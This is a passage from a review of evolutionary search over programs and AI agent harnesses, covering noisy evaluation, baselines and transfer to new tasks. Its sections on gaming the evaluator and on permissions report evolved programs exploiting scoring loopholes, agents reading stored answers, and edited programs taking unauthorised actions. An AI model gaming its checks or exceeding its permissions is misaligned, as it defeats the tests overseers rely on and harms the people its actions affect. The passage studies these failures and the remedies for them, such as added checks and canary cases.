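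The researchers then ran the chosen agents ten times on each exam. The agents' accuracy on AIME 2024 was lower than the searches had recorded, so luck had helped them get chosen. Random sampling had looked like the best of the three searches, but the new runs showed no clear difference between it and ShinkaEvolve. If one run of each method's agent were picked at random, ShinkaEvolve's would have a 49% chance of beating random sampling's.

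The comparison has two weaknesses. GPT-4o wrote the agents for ADAS, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for random sampling. Majority voting also suits AIME unusually well, because every answer is a whole number and matching answers are easy to count. An agent that handles service tickets has no such simple alternative. Neither weakness affects the drop on re-evaluation, which is good evidence that 90 runs per candidate were too few.

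Chance can affect the ranking of search methods as well as the choice of agents. According to *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), researchers usually run an evolutionary method only once, and sometimes up to three times, before comparing it with others.

### Testing the best candidates again

More runs would reduce the noise but are expensive. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that cutting the standard deviation on AIME 2025 to 0.5 points would take more than 60 runs per question, over 20 times the usual cost. Testing a single agent in the usual way already costs $1 to $10.

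They recommend an evaluation cascade, which tests every candidate briefly and then tests only the best ones further. AlphaEvolve and StarHarness use quick tests to discard bad candidates. The recommended cascade is also meant to identify which high scores were due to luck.

Suppose a search has 50 agents and 30 questions, and 90 attempts cost $6. The loop runs every agent three times on each question, then runs the top ten agents another ten times.

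| Procedure | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs for every agent | 4,500 | $300 |
| Ten runs for every agent | 15,000 | $1,000 |
| Three runs for every agent, then ten more for the top ten | 7,500 | $500 |

The cascade takes half as many runs as testing every candidate ten times. Scores from the second set of runs should replace the first scores, since averaging the two would keep some of the luck. If the agents were the 50 equal candidates from the earlier example and the retest used 300 independent trials, the winner would score about 44% instead of 52%. That is still 4 points too high, because the loop again picks the best of ten noisy scores. The final winner therefore needs one more test on fresh questions. Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 attempts for this test, with a 95% confidence interval.

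*VERSE* (2026) describes a smaller cascade, which measures the two best harnesses in the archive again and keeps the one with the better average.

Gideoni and colleagues also propose a different way to rank the finalists. Imagine an agent that always scores 20%, and another that scores 12% on nine runs out of ten and 100% on the tenth. The erratic agent has the higher mean, 20.8%, but loses to the steady one 90% of the time. The probability of dominance is the chance that one run of an agent beats one run of every other finalist. For $M$ agents with $N$ recorded scores each, it is

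$$P(A_1 > A_2, \ldots, A_M) = \frac{1}{N^M} \sum_{i_1=1}^{N} \cdots \sum_{i_M=1}^{N} S\big(a^{(1)}_{i_1}, \ldots, a^{(M)}_{i_M}\big),$$

where $a^{(m)}_i$ is the $i$-th score of agent $m$. $S$ is 1 if the first agent's score is the highest, 0 if another agent's is higher, and an equal share if there is a tie for first place. Ten agents with ten scores each give ten billion combinations, so in practice a program estimates the sum from a random sample of them. This uses scores the loop already has and needs no more model calls.

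The measure does not reflect the size of a win. A company that cares about the total number of tasks completed should still prefer the candidate with the higher mean, if it has enough runs to estimate that mean well.

With both remedies, random sampling found an agent that beat every agent the searches had chosen without them. That agent did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, so better scoring let the search catch up with this simple method but not clearly beat it.

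### Gaming the evaluator

A candidate games its evaluator when it raises the score without doing the task. Repeating the evaluation doesn't help, because the candidate gets the same undeserved score each time. Gaming can happen without anyone intending it, because selection favours whatever scores well.

Evolved programs often gamed their scores in the AlphaEvolve user study, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, in which 11 mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments. One program defined its own type of list and changed what the list's length meant. A critique agent checked the setup for known loopholes before each experiment and caught many, but others still appeared during the runs.

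Selection can spread an exploit quickly. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined transaction-scheduling programs. The best one scored five times the baseline because it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used this exploit. When the researchers required programs to schedule all 300, the method's apparent advantage over independent sampling on this task fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

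Another exploit in the same study was harder to find. The task was to plan data transfers at low cost, and the evaluator calculated the cost from network data in the candidate's own answer. Some plans delivered all the data but had a falsely low calculated cost. Rerunning them gave the same result, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the problem.

The most direct remedy is to add the missing check. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs chose which entries to keep in a language model's limited working memory. The evaluator did not initially check that they kept to the permitted number, and two programs exploited this gap. The researchers added the check, corrected both programs and retested them.

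Restricting what the proposer can edit may also help. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on evolving code for computer systems, reports that the model gamed its score more often and more subtly when it could rewrite whole files than when it made limited edits. But such restrictions reduce the freedom that makes whole-harness search attractive.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation. If this agent finds an exploit, the candidate can't become a parent. This can catch tricks that nobody wrote a test for, but the second agent is a model judge and can be wrong.

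Wahi argues that a judge should be able to reject a change but never overrule a failed mechanical check. One of his early loops tried to bring a judge's 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to people's by rewriting the judge's instructions. One candidate replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings in it, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 each time. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop accepted the broken instructions. A check that the judge had returned any ratings would have stopped this.

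He also adds canary cases, which no agent can pass honestly, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. In one of his systems, agents reached a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers, when their true rate was 68%. He draws only on his own systems and small test sets, so his account is better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they do.

### Properties that nobody scored

A candidate can also do the task without gaming the evaluator and still become worse in a way the evaluator doesn't measure. It can cost too much to run, like the ADAS-style agents that became more accurate but too expensive to use. It can also be hard to read. AlphaEvolve's programs often run to thousands of lines, and the mathematicians in the user study mostly judged them from plots and other outputs. One mathematician let an experiment run longer to see whether simpler solutions would emerge.

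Permissions matter more, because an agent that ignores them can do harm while completing its tasks. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that must check for permission before each protected action. The original program checked every time. The researchers had language models edit it to lower the cost of these checks, and accepted only versions that passed a full set of tests. One way to lower the cost was to store the answer and check again only when the permission's version number changed.

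After four rounds, the researchers introduced a rule that the tests had not covered. Permission now also depended on an outside condition, such as a grant from another party, which could change without affecting the version number. In 22 of the 24 searches with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor, the current program then took unauthorised actions. The programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to leave permitted work undone. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did the original program.

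Zhang and colleagues then gave the loops tests for the new rule. In 48 searches built with parts of existing systems, they compared loops that kept using old scores with loops that rescored the archive. Loops that kept the old scores continued to use unsafe programs in 22 searches, although the archive contained a correct one each time. When the loops rescored the archive, all 48 searches ended with a program that was correct on the main tests. On further tests that combined events in new ways, 43 of those programs were fully correct and 3 were still unsafe.

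Even with up-to-date tests, the loop needs a safe program to fall back on. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the safety tests. Keeping the current program therefore left an unsafe one running, while going back to the original program restored safety in all 14 cases. This worked because the rules had not changed in this experiment. If they had, the loop would first have needed to check that the original still passed.

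Which program the models edited also made a difference. Starting from 42 failed programs, the researchers ran six more rounds with the three models that had produced them. Fourteen searches ended with an unsafe program when the models edited the current program, compared with only one when they edited the original.

In these experiments, full testing rejects any candidate with a permission violation. If violations only lowered the score, a large enough saving could make up for them. In the main set of searches, where the rules stayed the same, loops that ran the full tests from the start still cut the cost of the permission service by more than 43% on average, and they ended with fully correct programs. That figure leaves out the cost of testing, and a program that is used only briefly may not save enough to cover it.

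## Does evolving programs beat plain sampling?

Even a loop with an accurate evaluator might gain nothing from evolution. A language model that writes 500 programs will write a few good ones whether or not it builds on earlier attempts. A fair test of evolutionary search compares it with sampling from the same model, on the same budget, without selected parents.

Two results from earlier sections suggest the difference between evolving programs and plain sampling may be small. A proposer produced slightly better agents when El and colleagues hid its earlier ones from it. When Oved and colleagues closed a loophole in one evaluator, evolution's apparent fivefold advantage over independent sampling almost disappeared.

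### What selection has to add

Suppose programs written from a fixed prompt have normally distributed scores, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 50 such programs scores about 122 on average, and the best of 200 about 127. An evolutionary search might instead generate the 200 programs in four rounds of 50, with each later round building on the best program from the round before.

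The result depends on how much of a parent's advantage its children inherit. Say that the children of a parent with score $s$ have an average score of

$$100 + b(s - 100).$$

If $b = 0$, the children inherit nothing, and evolution does no better than drawing 200 independent samples. If $b = 0.5$, the best programs of the four rounds score about 122, 134, 139 and 142. So even partial inheritance should give evolution a clear lead. But this calculation assumes scores vary as much in every round as in the first. If the children are near copies of their parent, their scores vary less and the gain is smaller.

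### Nine bounds at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues, who also ran the AIME experiment, compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple baselines on nine of the mathematical problems previously attempted with AlphaEvolve.

The first baseline, independent sampling, is the random sampling from the AIME experiment. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, works in generations of 20 programs. After the first generation, each prompt also contains three programs from the previous generation, along with their scores. The baseline picks these three at random, regardless of score, from the programs that ran without errors. After ten generations, it restarts from scratch.

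Every method had a $20 budget for model calls and the same short prompts, which contained almost no mathematical hints. The baselines used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve mixed that model with two cheaper ones from the same family. The researchers tuned ShinkaEvolve slightly because it was not competitive at its default settings. The table includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference, though its budget is unknown and probably much higher.

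| Problem | Better direction | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Down | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Up | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Down | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Down | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
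| Sums and differences of sets | Up | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Down | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Up | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | Up | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Up | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five and lost to it on two, but beat sequential sampling on three and lost to it on four.

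This pattern suggests that showing the model earlier programs helps somewhat, but that choosing the best ones adds little. The evidence is limited because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, some of the gaps are tiny, and ShinkaEvolve differs from the baselines in many ways besides selection. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can test many programs at once.

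The researchers generated more programs for the baselines than $20 would buy, so they could also estimate how often a smaller sample would succeed. If $c$ of $n$ independent programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, the chance that a random $k$ of them include at least one match is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If four of 2,000 programs are matches, for example, a search limited to 500 of them would find at least one match about 68% of the time. Averaged over the nine problems, both baselines compared well with ShinkaEvolve at every budget up to $20.

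The wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as using circles of different sizes. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with the short prompt. The same advice made both baselines worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect it was written to correct mistakes particular to ShinkaEvolve. If each method has its own prompt, a comparison may therefore reflect differences between the prompts more than differences between the methods.

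### How the search space limits the result

All the methods reached exactly the same bound on the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, a description of $f$ in terms of waves. Neither may be positive at the origin, and both must eventually stop being negative as we move away from it. If $A(f)$ is the distance beyond which $f$ is never negative, the problem is to find the largest constant $C$ such that

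$$A(f)\,A(\hat f) \geq C$$

for every such $f$ that is symmetric about the origin. Any particular function gives an upper bound on $C$, so a function with a smaller product gives a better bound.

Nobody can search over every possible function. Three mathematicians had earlier restricted the problem to sums of four terms,

$$f(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{3} \alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\, e^{-\pi x^2},$$

where each $H$ is a standard polynomial and only the coefficients $\alpha_n$ can vary. Their best coefficients gave a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve searched the same family of functions and reached 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both baselines.

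Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem, rescaling the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowing eight terms instead of four. With the same $20 budget, all three search methods reached a bound of 0.3482. Searching the original version had improved the old bound by 0.0002, and the reformulation improved it by a further 0.0039, about 20 times as much.

People supplied most of the progress in this case. The program still had to find good coefficients in the larger space, but any of the three methods could do that. A language model might well have suggested adding more terms, but these loops could not have added them, because the number of terms was fixed in the evaluator, which the loops could not edit. FunSearch had a similar limitation, since a person had to notice the symmetry that made larger cap sets reachable. Georgiev and colleagues list a bound of 0.3102 from other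 work, so even the eight-term family is restrictive.

Shrinking the search space has the opposite effect. When the researchers limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514, well below the usual 2.636. When they limited the functions in the minimum overlap problem to ten steps, all three stopped at 0.3824 instead of about 0.381.

However, the search space isn't always the limiting factor. All three methods fell well short of AlphaEvolve on the first autocorrelation inequality, sums and differences of sets, and touching spheres, even though those search spaces contained better answers than $20 of searching found.

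### Larger budgets and problems that need iteration

The problem of touching spheres shows why a larger budget might favour evolution. Matching AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres probably requires extending a known arrangement, but Gideoni and colleagues note that models tend to write down an arrangement directly, at least in their first answers. The researchers expected iterative methods to do better on such problems, but sequential sampling reached only 438 spheres, the same as independent sampling, perhaps because ten generations were too few.

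They think their findings probably hold for much larger budgets. They cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal mathematical proofs, in experiments costing hundreds of dollars each. But proof search differs from other kinds of search, and a simple loop can still use feedback from earlier attempts, so that result does not show that independent sampling would remain competitive over a long search.

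The researchers also ran both baselines on two sets of programming tasks. One, ALE-Bench LITE, consists of ten problems from AtCoder contests in which competitors write heuristics for hard optimisation problems. Each method wrote 50 programs per problem, and each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. The baselines write whole programs, whereas ShinkaEvolve often makes small edits to an existing file, so 50 attempts may have been too few for it to move far from a poor starting point.

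In MLE-bench, the second set, an agent enters past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. Both sampling methods were compared with AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for such competitions, and each method had 24 hours per competition. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six of ten competitions, but independent sampling beat AIDE on only two. Sequential sampling and AIDE each scored high enough for a medal in five competitions, and independent sampling did so in three.

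The baselines also needed a repair step for this test. The model's first programs almost never ran, often because the task description had left out some detail of the data, so the researchers let the model read the error messages and fix each program until it worked. Feedback from running the code was therefore essential on this test, but choosing parents by their scores still wasn't.

### What happens inside an evolutionary run

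*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines the searches themselves. Its dataset, EvoTrace, covers 121 runs of four systems (ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve, GEPA and EvoX) on 16 tasks, six from mathematics and the ten in ALE-Bench LITE. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and the dataset holds 10,672 programs with their parents, prompts and scores. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can return to any point in a run and try something different.

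A language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels matched a person's exactly in 74.5% of cases. The most common type was changing numerical settings, such as the number of restarts. The types most associated with a higher score were rarer:

| Type of edit | Odds of raising the score | Edits with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an outside library | 3.58 times as high | 104 |
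| Making the code more efficient | 1.61 times as high | 464 |
| Replacing a core part of the algorithm | 1.55 times as high | 1,075 |

To illustrate the first figure, if other edits raised the score 20% of the time, edits with that label would raise it about 47% of the time. The score rose sharply after one such edit, which rebuilt a program for the first autocorrelation inequality around two numerical optimisation libraries. But most edits have several labels, and the model's labels differed most from the human's on outside libraries. Changes to numerical settings were also more common than usual among the edits that set a new best score, so tuning has some use, even if the loops may spend too much effort on it.

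The loops also restored lines that they had deleted earlier in a program's ancestry. These made up about 30% of all added lines in the median run, and the share rose over the course of 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, an edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and another edit changed it back within a few iterations.

Pelleriti and colleagues describe the returning lines as identical to the deleted ones, but the rate defined in their appendix also counts comments, blank lines, and lines in which only the numbers differ. The share of exact reversals must therefore be lower than 30%. Some reversals are also reasonable, since a loop has to return to the old setting if the new one is worse.

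The best program was only a median of six steps from the first one in mathematics and four on ALE-Bench, so most programs in a run were not among its ancestors. Independent sampling is wasteful in a similar way, since it also discards every program but one.

To see how much luck a breakthrough involved, the researchers took 36 new best programs and gave a model each one's original prompt ten more times. The replays almost always ran but almost never reproduced the original program. Their median score was 76% of the original's, so most breakthroughs were better than a typical answer to the same prompt. This figure does not measure how much the parent program contributed, because it compares the replays with the breakthrough, not the parent.

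#### A tuning test with 24 calls

Many programs in these runs combine a good design with badly chosen numbers. EvoReplay separates the two by treating a program as a structure $s$ with a list of numerical settings $\theta$. If $f$ is the score, the tuning gap for a structure $s_0$ is

$$\Delta(s_0) = f^{*}_{\text{evo}} - \max_{\theta} f(s_0(\theta)),$$

where $f^{*}_{\text{evo}}$ is the best score of the whole evolutionary run. A large positive gap means that later changes to the design mattered. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning alone could have done as well.

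Nobody can try every setting, so Pelleriti and colleagues estimated the maximum score. They took a program from the middle of a run and asked a language model to pick up to eight numbers worth tuning and a range for each. Then they applied Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the scores so far to choose which settings to try next. They ran 24 evaluations, the first eight at random settings.

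Tuning improved the scores of 22 of 36 programs, made no difference to 8 and worsened 6. Of the 15 programs compared with the final result of the run they came from, 13 matched or beat it after tuning. In the most extreme case, a run on the Heilbronn problem finished at 0.521, while a tuned program from the same run reached 0.886.

Thirteen out of 15 is a striking result, but the sample is small and covers only mathematical tasks, where an exact score makes tuning easy. The result suggests that 24 evaluations of ordinary tuning can often replace much of the second half of a run. It doesn't show that a run can skip its early stages, because evolution produced the programs used in the test.

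#### Overfitting on ALE-Bench

AtCoder judges its contests on private tests that competitors can't see during development. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs from 30 pairings of a system and a problem on these tests. By their count, 9 pairings improved, 9 got worse despite a higher public score, and 12 did not change. Six of the declines were small.

The results depended on the system and the problem. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. The ALE-Bench comparison by Gideoni and colleagues used public scores, so the baselines' eight wins out of ten might not hold on the private tests. Independent sampling also picks the program with the highest public score, so we expect it to overfit too.

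### When the proposer can run experiments

The results so far mostly concern proposers that read some old programs and answer in a single step. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested a more capable kind of proposer. Its search has three islands, each run by an agent that keeps one continuous conversation throughout. Before submitting a program for scoring, the agent can write and run up to ten experiments. It can't see the evaluator's test cases, so for heuristic design it has to invent similar ones.

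The researchers also ran the same system without the experiments to measure the experiments' value. They included OpenEvolve as a second comparison and ran each method five times with each of three inexpensive models. One task was online bin packing, which FunSearch had also used. For the smallest standard problems, the table shows how far the number of bins exceeded the lower bound. Best fit exceeded it by 5.8% and FunSearch's rule by 5.3%. The new searches did not use these problems.

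| Model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% ($1.08 per run) | 5.1% ($0.42) | 5.1% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.1% ($4.48) | 5.6% ($0.56) | 5.0% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.1% ($3.69) | 5.3% ($0.34) | 5.5% ($1.10) |

Experiments also helped on the second task, scheduling jobs in a simulated workshop. With experiments, delays in new simulations were 14% to 16% shorter than under a published rule. The other two methods shortened delays by 0% to 8%.

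One agent's first submission shows how an experiment can lead to a better rule. The agent packed 400 lists of items with best fit and found that 58% of the wasted space lay in gaps of less than 20 units, which no item could fill. For each amount of room $L$ left in a bin, it then estimated the waste $U(L)$ that would remain at the end. Below 20, the waste is simply $L$. Above 20, it is between about 7 and 11. The new rule gives a bin the priority

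$$U(L) - U(L - a),$$

where $a$ is the size of the item. Suppose an item of size 20 could go into a bin with 32 units of room or one with 60, and take $U$ as 9 for any amount of room above 20. The first bin would end up with a useless gap of 12, so its priority is $9 - 12 = -3$. The second would have 40 left, so its priority is $9 - 9 = 0$, and the item goes there. FunSearch's evolved rule makes the same choice in the earlier example, but this agent derived its rule from measurements. It then used a simple numerical method to adjust $U$ before submitting anything.

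The experiments also helped with scientific equations, where the agent could see the data. On 12 problems, the agent with experiments recovered the structure of 11 equations for $6.54, while the one without them recovered six for $12.12. One equation described a population whose growth rises and falls at an unknown frequency. The agent with experiments scanned many frequencies before submitting anything, while one island without them had to try frequencies through the evaluator, from its 54th submission to its 107th. The researchers ran each method only once per equation, so some of the difference could be due to luck.

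This is good evidence that evolutionary search improves when its proposer can investigate a problem, but Peng and colleagues did not include a plain-sampling baseline, so it doesn't show that evolution beats sampling. They found no significant difference between OpenEvolve and their own system without experiments, although the two organise their searches quite differently. That agrees with the finding that the exact search procedure matters little. Independent agents that could run experiments but never saw one another's programs might do just as well as AgenticEvolve.

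The comparison is also less favourable at equal cost, because experiments made each run several times as expensive. On bin packing, they were still worth the money with every model, but on scheduling, the version without experiments was ahead at low budgets. Peng and colleagues did not give that version enough extra evaluations to match the total cost of the version with experiments.

### Autoresearch and classical tuning

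Numerical settings are a large part of what these loops change, so a classical optimiser is another natural baseline. The obvious place to test one is autoresearch, a small hill-climbing program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets an agent improve the training of a language model. According to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, on the website Garry's List, a person writes instructions in a text file, and the agent edits about 630 lines of training code. The agent then trains the model for five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the change, and repeats this all night.

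Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* that Karpathy's agent reached a score of about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. To compare this approach with classical methods, they used a program to extract 14 settings from the training code, such as the number of layers and several learning rates, and chose a range for each. Every method started from a score of about 0.991 and had 24 hours of training time. The table gives the average best score over three runs, with the standard deviation.

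| Method | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, a hybrid, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE (classical) | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing the code, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent editing the code, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
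| Random settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent choosing the 14 settings, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Language models were poor at tuning a fixed list of settings. The agent in the last row stayed close to its starting point, barely improved on it, and finished behind random search. The code-editing agents could change anything in the program, including the 14 settings, so their best possible score was at least as good as the classical methods'. But none had a better average than TPE within 24 hours. A larger search space takes longer to search.

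Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent with Opus 4.6 still falls short of TPE, but the gap is only 0.0002. That is far smaller than the variation between runs, so three runs can't show which is better. The comparison favours the agents by leaving out the language models' inference time, but the classical methods benefited from ranges that people had chosen. The study covers only one task and didn't test a language model that writes independent versions of the code.

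Centaur, the hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model, did best. CMA-ES keeps a running estimate of which settings work well and how they vary together, and uses it to draw the next trial. In 30% of trials, Centaur passes this estimate to the language model, which can replace the proposed settings. In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61, and the model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better.

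It isn't clear how much the language model's own proposals contributed. In the one run the researchers examined in detail, the model made 32% of the trials and found 25% of the improvements, so its trials were less productive than the others. Its trials may still have helped by steering CMA-ES towards better settings. Letting the model make 80% of the trials gave worse results than CMA-ES alone.

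A classical optimiser can adjust only the settings it is given. In an agent's harness, it could choose how many times to retry a failed command, but it couldn't write a new tool.

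## Do evolved harnesses help on new tasks and with other models?

A program that packs circles needs to find a good packing only once, but people want to reuse a harness on tasks that weren't used in the search. The weakest claim for an evolved harness is that it scores higher on the tasks used to evolve it. The harness is more useful if it also scores higher on new tasks of the same kind, or with a different base model.

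A harness can improve much more on the tasks used in the search than on new ones. *DarwinX* (2026) describes a search that used 94 training tasks. On the subset that the loop used to screen candidates, the score rose from 50.5% to 100%. On 41 tasks that the loop never used, it rose from 61.0% to 68.3%, or from 25 tasks solved to 28. With one attempt per task, a difference of three tasks could be luck.

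### Evolution compared with repeated attempts

Wang and colleagues tested whether harness evolution does better than trying each task several times. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has the same 89 tasks as version 2.0 but repairs faults in 28 of them. Every method began with an agent with only a bash tool and could make five attempts at each task.

Parallel sampling made five independent attempts, and sequential refinement based each attempt on the previous one. Harness evolution ran five rounds of Agentic Harness Engineering, attempting each task once per round, while harness scaling revised a separate harness for each task.

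In one setting, the agent had no tests and had to judge its own work. In the other, the task's tests gave feedback and identified successful attempts. The scores are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs each.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, single answer | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
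| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |

Without tests, harness evolution ended with a slightly lower score than the starting harness. The drop was largest with GPT-5.4, from 75.3 to 69.7. The loop could not reliably distinguish good edits from bad ones, so it returned the last harness it had written.

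With tests, the gap between 82.0 and 69.7 exaggerates the advantage of sampling, because the tests had already picked out a successful attempt for parallel sampling. This is also why its two scores are identical. In the last column, which compares the methods more evenly, parallel sampling leads harness evolution by 3 points and sequential refinement leads it by 8. But harness evolution's single-answer score is also disappointing because it is only 2 points above the initial harness, on the same tasks that guided the search. Running ten rounds instead of five raised the single-answer score for Opus 4.6 only from 73.0 to 73.6.

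A defender of harness evolution can object that this comparison doesn't resemble real use. Someone who asks an agent to fix a new bug rarely has a hidden test to pick the right answer out of five. A harness search also only has to be done once, and this one took 445 task attempts. For a company with 10,000 tasks, that would add about 4% to the number of attempts, while parallel sampling would multiply it by five.

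The objection is strong against the scores that depend on tests, but weaker against the first column, where the model chose among its own attempts and sampling still raised the score by 4 points. Even if a harness costs little to reuse, it is worth having only if it helps on tasks that weren't used in the search.

The evolved harness didn't help in the held-out experiment described at the start. On 34 unseen tasks, the score rose from 63.3 to 64.5 with Opus 4.6, stayed at 72.1 with GPT-5.4, and fell from 54.4 to 53.0 with GPT-5.4 mini, so the average remained at 63.2. After ten rounds, Opus 4.6 scored 63.0.

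A test of this size can rule out a large gain but not a modest one. Suppose the outcome on a typical task has a variance of 0.1 between attempts. With 34 tasks, three models and two runs, the standard error of the average change would be about 3 points, so the experiment could easily miss a true gain of 5 points.

The edits suggest why the gains were small. Many were sensible, such as a rule to copy fragile files before changing them and, later, code to enforce rules the agent had ignored. But a competent agent can often work these things out within one attempt, and the tasks that still failed mostly needed harder reasoning. Harness scaling also often recorded facts about a single task. For example, when a task involved counting the tokens in a dataset, it added the dataset's column names and the correct tokenizer setting to the prompt. The agent then passed, but those details don't help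 with other tasks.

Wang and colleagues also suspect that Terminal-Bench is an unpromising place to look for improvement. A shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks that current models can solve, and developers may already have trained their models for this kind of work.

### Harnesses fitted to a single game

The same researchers therefore tried harder and less familiar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which the player sees a grid of coloured cells, receives no instructions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score for a level compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number a human needs:

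$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right).$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human on a level scores 0.25 for that level. Later levels count more toward the game's total score.

The starting point was VISTA, a hand-built harness for visual games, with its memory switched off. A second version restored the memory, where the agent keeps notes about the game, and a third also let the agent write tools, skills and hooks while it played. Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games.

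| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex, unchanged | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA without memory | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA with memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA with memory, tools, skills and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With Opus 4.8, the full version beat VISTA without memory on 19 games, tied on two and lost on four, a lead too broad to be explained by luck on a few games.

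The agents relied mainly on tools and almost never wrote hooks. Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and called them about 132 times, while GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 20 and called them about 197 times.

In one game, the player has to match small symbols. When GPT-5.6 Terra could only keep notes, it misread the symbols, tried combinations one after another, and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write code, it made one tool to extract each symbol's exact 5 × 5 pattern and another to compare the patterns under every rotation and reflection, because matching symbols could be rotated or mirrored. It finished all six levels in 256 actions.

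Another game involves rotating rings of tiles until certain tiles reach their targets. Opus 4.8 wrote a program that searched through possible sequences of moves, starting with the shortest. With this program, Opus 4.8 cleared the last level in 20 actions, compared with 133 when it had only notes and 159 for the human. In a third game, with moving objects and portals that throw the player across the board, it wrote a planner that predicted where everything would be on each turn, and scored 100, compared with 83.4 with only notes.

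The scoring rule favours this approach because it counts only actions in the game. An agent that replaces trial and error with computation scores better for using fewer actions, and the extra computation does not count against it. The methods had the same limit on actions but not on computation.

EdgeBench, the other set of games, has a stricter time limit. The agent has 12 hours to write and improve a program that plays a game such as NetHack, and time spent revising the harness counts toward those 12 hours. With Claude Code as the starting harness, revision raised Opus 4.8's average best score from 48.3 to 54.7. With Codex, it raised GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8. Scores improved in seven of the ten model-game pairings. The largest gain was Opus 4.8's on NetHack, from 44.3 to 61.3.

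In both sets, the agent adapted its harness to the game it was playing, and nobody tried the finished harness on a different game. Many of the tools would be of little use elsewhere. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote 17 tools for the symbol game, roughly one for each new layout. The experiments show that writing tools can be a better use of a limited number of moves than playing on with a fixed harness, but they did not test whether a search can produce a harness worth reusing.

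### Gains that carried over to unseen tasks

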